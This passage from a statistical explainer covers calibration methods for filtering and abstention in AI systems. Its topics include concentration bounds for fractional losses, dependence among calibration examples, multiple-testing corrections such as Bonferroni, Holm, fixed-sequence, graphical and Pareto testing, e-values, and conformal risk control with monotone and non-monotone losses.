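The Binomial formula requires every loss to be 0 or 1, but some losses are fractions. For example, if the loss is the share of wrong sentences in a report, two wrong sentences out of ten give a loss of 0.2. The total over n reports then no longer follows a Binomial distribution, and its distribution depends on how the fractions vary, which the user does not know. A concentration inequality bounds the probability that the average loss R̂ falls far below the true risk, whatever the distribution. The resulting p-value is at least as large as the exact one, and Farzaneh and Simeone show that any upper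 bound on a valid p-value is also valid.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest such p-value, for an average loss below α:

exp(−2n(α − R̂)²)

A sharper form of the inequality replaces the squared difference with the relative entropy, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

exp(−n h(R̂, α)), where h(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Bentkus's inequality goes back to the Binomial distribution and multiplies its tail by e, about 2.718:

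e × P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ nR̂, rounded up)

For any loss between 0 and 1, the tail probability is at most this factor times the Binomial tail probability. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend the smaller of the last two values, which they call the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value.

All of these formulas also apply to 0/1 losses, but in the running example they give larger p-values than the exact Binomial tail. With four misses, R̂ is 0.04 and the exact p-value is 0.024. Hoeffding's simple form gives exp(−0.72), or 0.49, and the relative-entropy form gives exp(−2.53), or 0.080. Bentkus's formula gives 2.718 × 0.0237, or 0.064. The Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value is the smaller of the last two, so it is also 0.064.

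| Misses out of 100 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Binomial tail | 0.0003 | 0.0019 | 0.0078 | 0.024 | 0.117 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 0.0008 | 0.0053 | 0.021 | 0.064 | 0.318 |
| Hoeffding, relative entropy | 0.0008 | 0.0059 | 0.026 | 0.080 | 0.360 |
| Hoeffding, simple form | 0.198 | 0.278 | 0.375 | 0.487 | 0.726 |

At a level of 5%, a result of four misses passes the exact test and fails all the others. The simple form can't pass at this level, since even zero misses would give a p-value of exp(−2), or 0.135. It allows for a variance of 0.25, that of a fair coin toss, whereas a 0/1 loss with a risk of 10% has a variance of only 0.09. Bates and colleagues say that users should always prefer the exact Binomial result when the loss is 0 or 1. This advice is easy to overlook because the general recipe in Learn then Test uses Hoeffding–Bentkus.

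The normal approximation errs in the opposite direction. Angelopoulos and colleagues include a p-value based on the central limit theorem for unbounded losses, and state that it is valid only as n grows. For four misses out of 100 it gives about 0.001, one-twentieth of the exact value, because it estimates the variability from the same few misses and so underestimates it. At the 5% level, this test would accept a filter with up to six misses. A filter with a risk just above 10% has six or fewer misses in nearly 12% of calibration sets, so the true error rate is more than double the nominal one. Bates and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations with a million repetitions per setting. When the true risk was small, the approximate bounds fell short of their nominal coverage unless the sample was large.

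For fractional losses, Bates and colleagues recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that adapts to how much the losses vary. To test whether the risk is below a value R, a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets, before seeing each loss L, that it will be lower than R. Each loss multiplies the capital by 1 + ν(R − L), where the stake ν lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier losses. If the true risk is R or more, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. At δ = 5%, a capital above 20 is therefore evidence that the risk is below R.

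Suppose each of 100 reports has 25 sentences, exactly one of which is wrong, so every loss is 0.04. Hoeffding–Bentkus uses only the average loss, so its p-value is again 0.064, which fails at the 5% level. In the betting game with R = 10%, the capital exceeds 20 after about 53 reports and ends above 300, so the threshold passes easily. The betting bound was also the tightest for all the fractional losses that Bates and colleagues tried in their simulations.

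### What counts as one calibration example

The Binomial formula also assumes independent losses, but losses from repeated runs on the same question are not independent. Suppose a filter shows one answer per question, and the model gets some questions right in every run and the others wrong in every run. If it fails on 12% of questions, the filter is unsafe at a target of 10%. A company that grades 20 runs on each of five questions has 100 grades but only five independent outcomes. With probability 0.88⁵, or 53%, the model gets all five questions right. The company then sees no failures in 100 runs, computes a p-value of 0.00003, and accepts the unsafe filter, an error the test should make at most 5% of the time.

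Using several claims from one response causes the same problem. A model that misidentifies a person in its first sentence may go on to give the wrong birthplace, employer and prizes. If the ten claims in each of ten responses were all right or all wrong together, then at a true error rate of 12% the 100 claims would contain no errors with probability 0.88¹⁰, or about 28%. Weaker dependence also increases the variance of the total number of errors. With m claims per response and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the claims were independent. For ten claims and a correlation of 0.2 this factor is 2.8, so the error rate among 100 claims varies as much as it would among about 36 independent ones.

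The remedy is to reduce each response to a single loss. The all-or-nothing sentence loss of Quach and colleagues does this and allows the exact Binomial test. The share of wrong claims is a milder loss, but it requires one of the bounds for fractions. A third option is to draw one claim at random from each response, or from each image when the claims describe images, and grade only that claim. The result is again 0 or 1, and its average over many responses equals the average share of wrong claims, so the exact test applies, though the random draw adds some randomness. Both averages give short and long responses the same weight, so they can differ from the error rate over all claims pooled.

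Sampling many answers per question is harmless if they are all combined into one loss, as in the algorithm of Quach and colleagues. *BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a system that answers either directly or after looking up documents. It draws 20 answers per question, but only to measure the model's uncertainty. The loss comes from a separate answer, the model's most likely one, so each question still counts once. Later turns of a conversation depend on earlier ones, and Quach and colleagues exclude such dialogues from their guarantee. A company with many separate conversations could treat each whole conversation as one example.

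Losses can also be dependent because of the data source. Quach and colleagues drew their calibration and test examples from a pool of 19,658 chest X-rays of only 6,053 patients, an average of more than three images each. An unusual long-term condition may cause a miss in every image of a patient. Random splits of the pool do not expose this problem, because images of the same patient can land in both the calibration and the test part. The experiments therefore support the guarantee more strongly for further images of these patients than for images of new patients. A hospital that wants a guarantee for new patients could calibrate on one randomly chosen image per patient, which makes the losses independent if the patients are. The risk would then be an average over patients, with each patient weighted equally regardless of how many X-rays they have.

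## Correcting for testing many thresholds

The Binomial-tail test at the 5% level has at most a 5% chance of accepting any single unsafe threshold, but the company in the running example tests ten thresholds. Each additional unsafe threshold on the grid adds another chance of getting a low miss count by luck.

Suppose a developer tries 50 filter settings, all with a true risk just above the 10% target, and grades a fresh set of 100 questions for each. Each setting has a 2.4% chance of passing at the 5% level. The probability that at least one of the 50 passes is 1 − 0.976⁵⁰, or about 70%, and a developer who then deploys the best-looking setting deploys an unsafe one. A stricter level for each test lowers this probability, but it still grows with the number of tests. Farzaneh and Simeone calculate that 50 independent tests at the 1% level produce at least one false rejection with probability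 39.5% if every null hypothesis is true.

### The family-wise error rate and the central theorem

The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability that a procedure rejects at least one true null hypothesis, which here means declaring at least one unsafe threshold valid. A procedure controls the FWER at level δ if this probability is at most δ, no matter which thresholds are unsafe.

The main theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues states that any such procedure, applied to valid p-values, returns a valid set for which

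P( R(λ) ≤ α for every λ in the valid set ) ≥ 1 − δ

To prove this, let U be the set of thresholds on the grid whose risk is above α. U is unknown, but it does not depend on the calibration data. By the definition of the FWER, the valid set contains a member of U with probability at most δ. Otherwise, every threshold in the valid set has a risk of at most α. This is trivially true if the valid set is empty.

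The guarantee covers all the thresholds in the set together, so the user may pick any of them, for any reason, using the same data. A separate 95% guarantee for each threshold would not allow this, because a user who looks for the smallest output sets might systematically pick thresholds whose guarantees failed. Under the theorem, at least 95% of calibrations produce a valid set with no unsafe thresholds, and in those calibrations any choice from the set is safe. Quach and colleagues rely on this when they choose the most efficient valid configuration, as measured on the calibration questions.

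The theorem's guarantee covers the risk but not the estimated number of answers kept. A threshold chosen because it kept few answers on the calibration questions will probably keep slightly more on new ones. The user must also choose one correction procedure beforehand, because running two at 5% each and keeping the more convenient valid set raises the limit on the failure probability to 10%.

### Bonferroni and Holm

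The Bonferroni correction accepts a threshold if its p-value is at most δ/K, where K is the number of thresholds tested. Each unsafe threshold is therefore accepted with probability at most δ/K. The probability of accepting at least one unsafe threshold is at most the sum of these probabilities, and there are at most K unsafe thresholds, so the FWER is at most K × δ/K = δ. This bound holds however strongly the p-values depend on one another.

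With ten thresholds and δ = 0.05, the cut-off is 0.005. The thresholds 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 pass, with p-values of 0.0003, 0.0019 and 0.0019, while 0.20 fails with 0.0078. The correction lowers the permitted number of misses from four to two. The company would probably deploy 0.15, the strictest of the three valid thresholds, since a stricter filter never leaves more answers to read.

Holm's procedure sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with δ/K, the next with δ/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its cut-off. It accepts the thresholds before that point as safe. To see why this is valid, suppose that m thresholds are unsafe. By the Bonferroni argument, all their p-values exceed δ/m with probability at least 1 − δ. When they do, the procedure accepts no unsafe threshold, because the first unsafe one in the sorted list comes after at most K − m safe ones,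 so its cut-off is at most δ/m and its p-value exceeds that cut-off.

In the running example, Holm's first four cut-offs are 0.0050, 0.0056, 0.0063 and 0.0071. The fourth p-value, 0.0078, is just above its cut-off, so Holm's procedure selects the same three thresholds. Farzaneh and Simeone point out that Holm's valid set always contains Bonferroni's and requires no extra assumptions, so Bonferroni's only advantage is simplicity. They also describe two refinements that do require assumptions, though neither would add a fourth threshold here. Hochberg's procedure uses Holm's cut-offs but works from the largest p-value downwards, and it needs independent or positively dependent p-values. Šidák's correction requires independence and raises the Bonferroni cut-off from 0.005 to 0.0051.

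### Correlation between neighbouring thresholds

Bonferroni's proof adds up the probabilities of the errors, which overstates the chance of at least one error when errors occur together, as they usually do for neighbouring thresholds. The company's filter missed the same four questions at 0.25 and at 0.30. An unusually easy set of questions that makes one unsafe threshold look safe will also make the next one look safe. Ten correlated tests therefore carry less risk of a false acceptance than ten independent ones.

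The simple filter keeps every answer above a score, so a stricter threshold misses every question that a more permissive one misses. An unsafe threshold can therefore pass only if the most permissive unsafe one also passes. With a limit of two misses, the probability that any unsafe threshold passes is at most 0.19%. The company was willing to accept 5%, so Bonferroni is much stricter than necessary.

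A finer grid increases this waste. With 50 thresholds instead of ten, the cut-off falls to 0.001 and only thresholds with at most one miss pass, although most of the added thresholds nearly duplicate the old ones. With 2,000 thresholds, even a threshold with no misses on 100 questions fails. Large calibration sets reduce the effect. In an image-labelling task with 4,000 calibration images and 1,001 thresholds, Angelopoulos and colleagues report a median of five labels per image with Bonferroni and six with the less conservative method described next.

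Statisticians have tried to exploit the correlation directly. The Westfall–Young procedure repeatedly shuffles the data to estimate how small the smallest p-value tends to be under the null hypotheses. Farzaneh and Simeone note that the shuffle must be valid under those hypotheses. Such a shuffle is hard to find for miss risks, since shuffling the reference answers among the questions would produce a filter that almost always misses, not one with a risk near 10%. Another approach is to bound the risk from above at all thresholds at once. Angelopoulos and colleagues derived such a bound, but it stayed very conservative until the calibration set reached about 100,000 examples.

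### Testing in a fixed order

Fixed-sequence testing uses the full level δ for each test instead of dividing δ among the thresholds. The user orders the thresholds before seeing the calibration data, tests them in that order, and stops at the first failure. The valid set contains every threshold that passed.

For the proof, let λ* be the first unsafe threshold in the order. The order and the true risks determine λ* before any data arrive, although the user does not know which threshold it is. The procedure cannot accept any unsafe threshold without first accepting λ*, and a single test at level δ accepts λ* with probability at most δ. Angelopoulos and colleagues state that the FWER exactly equals the probability that λ* passes its own test. This equality holds only if the earlier thresholds pass whenever λ* does, but it explains why the procedure's FWER can be close to δ.

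For the miss loss, the natural order starts at the most permissive threshold, because keeping more answers never causes a miss. The thresholds from 0.05 to 0.30 all have p-values below 0.05, and the procedure stops at 0.35, where the p-value is 0.117. The valid set now has six thresholds instead of three, and the company can deploy 0.30 instead of 0.15. For the loss that Quach and colleagues use to select sentences, the order would start at the strictest threshold, because highlighting nothing always counts as a success.

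An uncorrected scan at 0.05 would accept the same six thresholds. In this filter the miss count never falls as the threshold rises, so the p-values are already sorted along the testing order, and an uncorrected scan amounts to a fixed-sequence test. The scan is valid here only because the miss count behaves this way. With the three interacting thresholds of Quach and colleagues, a stricter setting can prevent a miss, so an uncorrected scan no longer works.

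A bad order can make the procedure useless, although the guarantee still holds. If the company starts from the strict end, the first p-value is 0.999 and the valid set is empty. A single misplaced threshold can leave the valid set nearly empty. In the order 0.05, 0.40, 0.10 and so on, the procedure accepts 0.05, fails at 0.40 and never tests the rest.

Sorting the thresholds by their calibration p-values to avoid bad orders would make λ* depend on the data, and the proof would fail. With the 50 unsafe settings above, the procedure would first test the one that happened to have the smallest p-value, and would accept it about 70% of the time.

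### Several starting points and transferable budgets

Sometimes the safe thresholds lie in the middle of the grid, and a sequence from either end would stop immediately. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest a multi-start version for such cases, with perhaps 20 equally spaced starting points. Each sequence runs at level δ divided by the number of starts. The first unsafe threshold after each starting point again does not depend on the data, so the sequences' error probabilities add up to at most δ.

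In the running example, starting at 0.05 and 0.25 gives each sequence a level of 0.025, and the same six thresholds pass. With five starts, the level is 0.01 and only the first four pass. The user relies less on a single order as the number of starts grows, and if every threshold is a starting point, the procedure is the same as Bonferroni.

Angelopoulos and colleagues simulated such a V-shaped risk with 5,000 examples and 1,000 thresholds. At a risk target of 15%, fixed-sequence testing certified thresholds up to 0.53, while Bonferroni certified none. At 20%, both methods reached 0.56. The ordering therefore helped most when only a narrow range of thresholds was safe.

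Graphical procedures, which medical statisticians developed for clinical trials with several outcomes, are more flexible. Each threshold i starts with a share δᵢ of the error budget, and the shares add up to δ. Arrows between the thresholds carry weights gᵢⱼ, which specify how much of its share threshold i passes to threshold j if it is accepted. The weights leaving any threshold add up to at most 1. The algorithm accepts any threshold whose p-value is at most its current share and then updates the others:

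δⱼ ← δⱼ + δᵢ gᵢⱼ

It also redirects the arrows that led to the accepted threshold, so that later transfers bypass it:

gₖⱼ ← (gₖⱼ + gₖᵢ gᵢⱼ) / (1 − gₖᵢ gᵢₖ)

Putting the whole budget on the first threshold, with an arrow of weight 1 from each threshold to the next, gives fixed-sequence testing. Equal shares with equal arrows between all thresholds give Holm's procedure. A compromise, the fallback procedure, starts with equal shares but passes each one only to the next threshold in line. In the running example, every threshold starts with 0.005:

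| Threshold λ | Share when tested | p-value | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0003 | yes |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0019 | yes |
| 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.0019 | yes |
| 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.0078 | yes |
| 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.024 | yes |
| 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.024 | yes |
| 0.35 | 0.035 | 0.117 | no |
| 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50 | 0.005 each | 0.451 and above | no |

The fallback procedure finds all six thresholds, and a bad order affects it much less than fixed-sequence testing. When it starts from the strict end, the first seven thresholds fail, but it still tests 0.15 at level 0.005. That threshold passes, and so do 0.10 and 0.05. The procedure therefore returns the same set as Bonferroni, whereas fixed-sequence testing in that order returned nothing.

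Graphs are also useful when there are two thresholds. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied them to an image classifier with one threshold for flagging unfamiliar images and another for the size of its prediction sets, which gave about a million threshold pairs. With δ = 10%, the graphical procedure violated the risk targets in 10% of random data splits. This suggests that the procedure used most of the error probability it was allowed, although some violations may be due to measurement noise, since each split used only 2,000 images to measure the risks.

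### Pareto testing

Configurations of several thresholds, such as the three that Quach and colleagues use, have no obvious order. Pareto testing, a method by Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues, learns an order from part of the calibration data and runs the tests on the rest.

Suppose the company has graded 200 questions and splits them into two halves. It uses the first half to estimate the miss risk and the average number of answers for every configuration. It then drops each configuration for which another does at least as well on both measures and better on one. The configurations that remain form the estimated Pareto frontier. The company orders them by their p-values on the first half and runs fixed-sequence testing on the second half. Here is an invented example with five configurations:

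| Configuration | Misses in first 100 | Answers per question | Misses in second 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6.0 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4.1 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 4.8 | not tested |
| D | 6 | 3.0 | 7 |
| E | 14 | 1.9 | not tested |

Configuration C drops out because B has both fewer misses and fewer answers. On the second half, A and B pass with p-values of 0.008 and 0.024, and the procedure stops at D, whose p-value is 0.21. The company deploys B. Farzaneh and Simeone prove the method valid by noting that the two halves are independent, so the order can be treated as fixed in advance when testing on the second half. An inaccurate frontier or a poor order makes it harder to find good configurations but does not affect the guarantee.

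Splitting the data leaves a smaller test set. If the company had only 100 questions and used 50 for the tests, a configuration could pass with at most one miss in 50, or 2%, compared with four in 100 without the split. On a one-dimensional grid with an obvious order, the split would waste data.

The same approach can control several risks at once. The null hypothesis for each configuration is then that at least one risk exceeds its target, and the combined p-value is the largest of the separate p-values. This is valid because the largest p-value is small only if all of them are, including the p-value for any risk that exceeds its target. In a wireless-network example by Farzaneh and Simeone, Pareto testing controlled the delay for both classes of users. Controlling it for only one class left the other above its target in 83% or 87% of runs, depending on which class was controlled.

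### Why controlling the false discovery rate is not enough

Many fields that run thousands of tests control the false discovery rate (FDR) instead of the FWER. The FDR is the expected share of unsafe thresholds in the valid set, counted as zero if the set is empty. Controlling the FDR allows a few unsafe thresholds into the set as long as it also contains many safe ones.

The best-known method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kδ/K, and accepts the thresholds with the k smallest p-values. In the running example, the sixth p-value is 0.024 and its cut-off is 0.030, so six thresholds pass, with no need to order them in advance. Farzaneh and Simeone state the guarantee for independent p-values. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version allows any dependence between the p-values but divides the cut-offs by 1 + 1/2 + … +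 1/K. For ten thresholds this divisor is 2.93, and only three thresholds pass.

A low FDR does not protect a user who picks one threshold from the set. Suppose a procedure always returns 20 thresholds, of which only the strictest is unsafe, so its FDR is 5%. A user who wants as few answers as possible picks the strictest threshold and deploys an unsafe filter every time. The FDR would limit the failure probability only if the user drew a threshold from the set at random, because the chance of drawing an unsafe one would then equal the FDR.

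An example in the monograph by Farzaneh and Simeone has this weakness. The task is to choose from 100 prompts that make Llama-3-8B-Instruct classify film reviews, with an error rate of at most 20%. The procedures control the FDR at 10%, and the user deploys the shortest certified prompt. The researchers expect shorter prompts to be less reliable, so this rule favours the certified prompts that are most likely to be unsafe. An extension of Pareto testing that uses prior knowledge about the prompts found shorter ones than the other methods, but the FDR guarantee does not give the probability that the deployed prompt exceeds the error target.

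### Stopping early with e-values

So far the company has graded a fixed number of questions and then computed its p-values once. It could instead check the results as they come in and stop grading once a threshold looks safe, but with ordinary p-values this invalidates the guarantee. Suppose the company tests a single threshold whose true risk is just above 10%, recomputes the p-value after every question, and stops when the p-value falls to 0.05. It then has an 11.5% probability of accepting the unsafe threshold within 100 questions, and this probability rises as it grades more.

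An e-value allows such checks. It is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. By Markov's inequality, it then reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, so the test rejects the null hypothesis when the e-value is at least 1/δ, or 20 for δ = 5%. The gambler's capital in the betting test for fractional losses is an e-value, and it also works for 0/1 losses. With a target of 10% and a constant stake of 0.8, each success multiplies the capital by 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 1.08, and each miss multiplies it by 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

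The 5% limit applies to the capital ever reaching 20, so the company can check the capital as often as it likes. A threshold with no misses reaches 20 after 39 questions, and the company could stop there. If the result is inconclusive, it can grade more questions and continue from the current capital. Independent e-values for the same hypothesis can also be multiplied. In Farzaneh and Simeone's example, two laboratories have e-values of 7.3 and 8.7. Neither reaches 20, but their product of 63.5 does.

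E-values also let the user choose δ after seeing the data, but the guarantee then holds only on average. The ratio of the false-rejection probability to the chosen level is at most 1 when averaged over the levels the user might choose. The ratio can be higher for a particular level, and Farzaneh and Simeone note that a guarantee for every chosen level is generally unattainable.

The flexibility comes at the cost of power. After 100 questions, the capital in the running example is as follows:

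| Misses out of 100 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final capital | 570 | 148 | 38 | 9.9 |
| Exact Binomial p-value | 0.0003 | 0.0019 | 0.0078 | 0.024 |

A threshold with four misses passes the exact test at 5%, but its final capital is below the required 20. Even the best constant stake, about 0.67, would have raised it only to about 12.6. Fixed-sequence testing based on final capital therefore accepts four thresholds instead of six. Bonferroni requires a capital of 10/0.05 = 200, which only λ = 0.05 reaches. If the company is going to grade all 100 questions anyway, it should use the exact p-values.

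Adaptive Learn then Test, which Zecchin and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses e-values to decide which settings to test next. Every setting starts with an e-value of 1. In each round, the procedure selects one or more settings, evaluates them on new data and updates their e-values. A common rule usually selects the uncertified setting with the highest e-value but sometimes picks one at random, so that an unlucky start does not exclude a good setting. The procedure then computes each setting's p-value as 1 divided by its highest e-value so far and applies an FWER correction. It stops when it has certified enough settings or reached its testing limit, and the guarantee holds whenever it stops.

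Farzaneh and Simeone tested the method on 20 settings of a wireless scheduler, with up to 2,000 rounds and δ = 10%. The baseline also used e-values but chose settings at random. With FWER control, the adaptive method took about 335 rounds to certify half the share of safe settings that the baseline had certified by the end. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of choosing settings adaptively, but it doesn't show an advantage over exact p-values on a fixed data set.

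The savings for a filter on sampled answers depend on how the settings differ. If only the threshold differs, one graded batch of answers can be used to test every setting, and the savings come from stopping early. If the prompts or temperatures differ, each setting needs its own samples and grades, so concentrating on the promising settings can save much more.

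## Guarantees on average and guarantees with high confidence

In the running example, fixed-sequence testing allows at most four misses out of 100. The 2022 rule, conformal risk control (CRC) in the narrow sense, limits only the average risk, so it allows more misses.

### The rule and its proof

Let k be the number of misses at a threshold. The rule deploys the strictest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

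The added 1 in the numerator counts the next question, whose outcome is still unknown, as a miss. With n = 100 and α = 10%, k + 1 can be at most 10.1, so the rule allows at most nine misses. The company deploys λ = 0.40, compared with 0.30 under fixed-sequence testing and 0.15 under Bonferroni. For fractional losses, the sum of the losses replaces k and the largest possible loss replaces the added 1.

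The guarantee is that a new question ends in a miss with probability at most α. The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues requires the 100 calibration questions and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 101 is equally likely. This is weaker than the independence that the Binomial test needs. In the running example, the argument goes as follows:

1. Imagine an observer who also knows the outcomes for the new question and picks the strictest threshold with at most ten misses among all 101. Call it λ*. It depends on the 101 questions but not on their order.
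2. The new question is equally likely to be any of the 101, so it is a miss at λ* with probability at most 10/101, or 9.9%.
3. The company's threshold has at most nine misses among the 100, and therefore at most ten among the 101. Since λ* is the strictest threshold with that property, the company's threshold is no stricter than λ*.
4. A more permissive filter never turns a success into a miss. The new question can therefore be a miss at the company's threshold only if it is also a miss at λ*, which has probability at most 9.9%.

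Only the last step needs a monotone loss. The theorem also assumes that the most cautious setting never misses, which is false when the model samples no admissible answer. If no threshold qualifies, the company should therefore return none instead of the most permissive one. SAFER also filters its samples with this rule.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that, for coverage, the rule is the same as split conformal prediction. In the earlier example with 500 images and α = 10%, it allows 49 misses, so the cut-off was the 451st smallest score.

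### How far one calibration can exceed the target

On a very fine grid without ties, the true risk of the threshold that CRC picks from 100 questions follows a Beta(10, 91) distribution, with a mean of 9.9% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The risk exceeds 10% in 45% of calibrations and exceeds 15.2% in 5% of them. The 45% is also the p-value of nine misses in the running example. The last two columns of the table below apply each rule's limit on misses to such a grid.

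| Rule | Misses accepted | Threshold deployed | Average true risk | Calibrations with a risk above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRC | 9 | 0.40 | 9.9% | 45% |
| Fixed-sequence testing | 4 | 0.30 | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| Bonferroni, ten thresholds | 2 | 0.15 | 3.0% | 0.2% |

A larger calibration set brings the rules closer together. With 1,000 questions, CRC allows up to 99 misses and fixed-sequence testing allows up to 84. CRC's risk still exceeds 10% in about 48% of calibrations, but the standard deviation of that risk falls to 0.9 percentage points, so most of the excesses are small.

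Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on a model that marks polyps in images of the gut. They used 1,000 calibration images and set a 10% limit on the average share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the measured risk averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. Many splits must therefore have exceeded 10%, although part of the spread comes from measuring the risk on only 781 images.

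### One deployment or many recalibrations

A company that calibrates once and then answers questions for a year depends on the risk of that one threshold. If the risk is 14%, it stays at 14% all year, even if other calibration sets would have produced thresholds with lower risk. The high-confidence guarantee suits this case, but it requires a more permissive filter, which leaves users with more answers to read.

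If the company recalibrates every week on fresh questions, the good and bad weeks tend to cancel out. The average guarantee then limits the expected share of misses over the year, and the stricter filter does not increase that share. The same applies to a provider that calibrates separately for each of 1,000 customers and cares about the total number of misses. But each customer has only one threshold, and for nearly half of the customers, the risk at that threshold could be above the target.

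Either guarantee can be converted into the other, but the conversion is wasteful. A high-confidence guarantee with α = 10% and δ = 5% implies an average risk of at most 0.95 × 10% + 5%, or 14.5%. In the other direction, if the average risk is at most 0.5%, then by Markov's inequality the risk reaches 10% in at most 5% of calibrations. The company would need at least 199 questions without a miss for CRC to accept a threshold at the 0.5% target, whereas the exact Binomial test with α = 10% and δ = 5% needs only 29.

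### Voting among reasoning chains

Language models often do better on a hard problem if they solve it several times and take a vote, but the majority can still be wrong. *Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) uses CRC to decide when such a system should abstain. The model writes 16 chains of reasoning for each problem, and a second model scores their quality. Higher-scoring chains get more weight, and the system selects the answer with the most weight. If that answer's share of the total weight is above λ, the system gives the answer, and otherwise it abstains.

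The loss is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer and 0 if it gives a right one or abstains. Raising λ only turns answers into abstentions, so it never increases the loss. The rule picks the lowest λ for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α, where k is the number of wrong answers the system gives on the n calibration problems. Gu and colleagues used 200 calibration problems, so k can be at most 19 when α is 10%.

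The table gives averages over 20 random splits. GSM8K contains grade-school problems, MATH contains competition problems, and MATH-Hard is the hardest part of MATH. The models are small and open, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

| Problems and model | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy at a 10% target | Share answered | Accuracy at a 5% target | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, R1-Qwen-1.5B | 87.4% | 90.1% | 95% | 94.9% | 80% |
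| MATH, Qwen3-1.7B | 72.0% | 87.2% | 75% | 92.3% | 63% |
| MATH-Hard, Qwen3-8B | 53.4% | 83.2% | 55% | 90.2% | 45% |
| MATH, Qwen3-14B | 86.8% | 89.0% | 96% | 93.5% | 77% |

The accuracies after abstention cover only the problems the system answered, whereas the target limits wrong answers as a share of all problems. On MATH-Hard, the system met the 10% target on average, yet about 17% of its answers were wrong.

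Abstention improves accuracy only if right answers pass the threshold more often than wrong ones. Judging by the MATH-Hard figures, the system gave about 86% of its right answers and about 20% of its wrong ones at the 10% target. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the vote shares separated right from wrong answers poorly and abstention helped little. Weighting the votes mostly increased the share of problems answered. On GSM8K with the smallest model, CRC answered 84% of the problems with unweighted votes and 95% with weighted votes at the 10% target.

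The average share of wrong answers stayed below 10% for most models but reached 10.7% for Qwen3-14B on MATH. Gu and colleagues attribute the excess to variation between splits and say that the guarantee does not hold for each calibration separately. With 200 problems and finely spread vote shares, the true error rate would vary between calibrations with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

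### Why a filter's loss can rise as the filter gets stricter

As a simple filter gets stricter, misses become more likely and wrong answers become less likely. Other losses can both rise and fall. Suppose the loss is the share of wrong answers among those the filter keeps. In the example about the planet with the shortest day, the filter keeps the wrong answer "Saturn" and the right answer "Jupiter" at λ = 0.30, so the loss is 50%. At 0.40 it keeps only "Saturn", and the loss is 100%. At 0.50 it keeps nothing, and the loss is 0. A loss that combines misses with a penalty for long lists can also rise and fall, as can the miss loss when several thresholds interact.

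With such a loss, the company's threshold may be more cautious than λ* and still fail on the new question where λ* would have succeeded, so the last step of the proof no longer works. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target.

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show how this failure depends on the size of the grid. In their version of the counterexample, m unsafe thresholds have independent losses and the same risk p, which is above the target α. One more threshold has zero risk. The rule checks the unsafe thresholds first and stops as soon as a threshold qualifies. If each unsafe threshold qualifies with probability q, the average risk is p(1 − (1 − q)ᵐ). With n = 100, α = 10% and p = 20%, q is about 0.23%. The average risk is then 0.5% for ten unsafe thresholds,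 4% for 100 and 18% for 1,000.

One remedy is to replace the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. The new loss is monotone and never lower than the original, so the CRC guarantee holds again. However, the new loss can be much higher than the original. In the planet example, the loss at λ = 0.30 would rise from 50% to 100% because the loss at 0.40 is 100%.

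### Correcting the target instead of the loss

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, leaves the loss unchanged and studies how much the choice of threshold depends on any single example. Each of n + 1 examples is left out in turn, and the procedure chooses a threshold from the other n and incurs a loss on the one left out. The procedure is β-stable if the average of these losses exceeds the average loss of a reference procedure that sees all n + 1 examples by at most β in expectation. Under exchangeability, the new question is as likely as any other to be the one left out. Therefore, if the reference procedure has an average risk of at most α − β, the β-stable procedure has an average risk of at most α. For monotone losses, CRC has β = 0, which recovers the 2022 theorem.

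When the aim is to limit errors among the answers a system gives, β is at most

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

where K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when one example is removed. In a test on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, with 1,000 calibration images and a 90% accuracy target, Angelopoulos estimated β at 0.006. Without a correction, accuracy was a hair below 90%, and with one it was slightly above. Learn then Test with δ = 10% was much more conservative.

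These estimates come from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the calibration set. Angelopoulos leaves a proof that they are reliable to future work, so in practice the corrected method has no finite-sample guarantee unless the user has a proven bound on β. Some correction is necessary in general, since *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration* gives an exact counterexample to linear expectation constraints, a related method that has no correction.

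Aldirawi and colleagues derive a correction that requires no estimate. For losses between 0 and 1 and a grid of m thresholds, CRC has an average risk of at most α + D, where

D = √( log(2m) / (2n) ) + 1 / ( 2√( 2n log(2m) ) )

The calibration examples must be independent, and the rule's fallback, the last threshold on the grid, must have a true risk of at most α. To bring the average risk down to α, the user runs the rule at α − D, and the fallback's true risk must then be at most α − D. They also prove that no correction of smaller order than √(log m / n) suffices for this rule in general.

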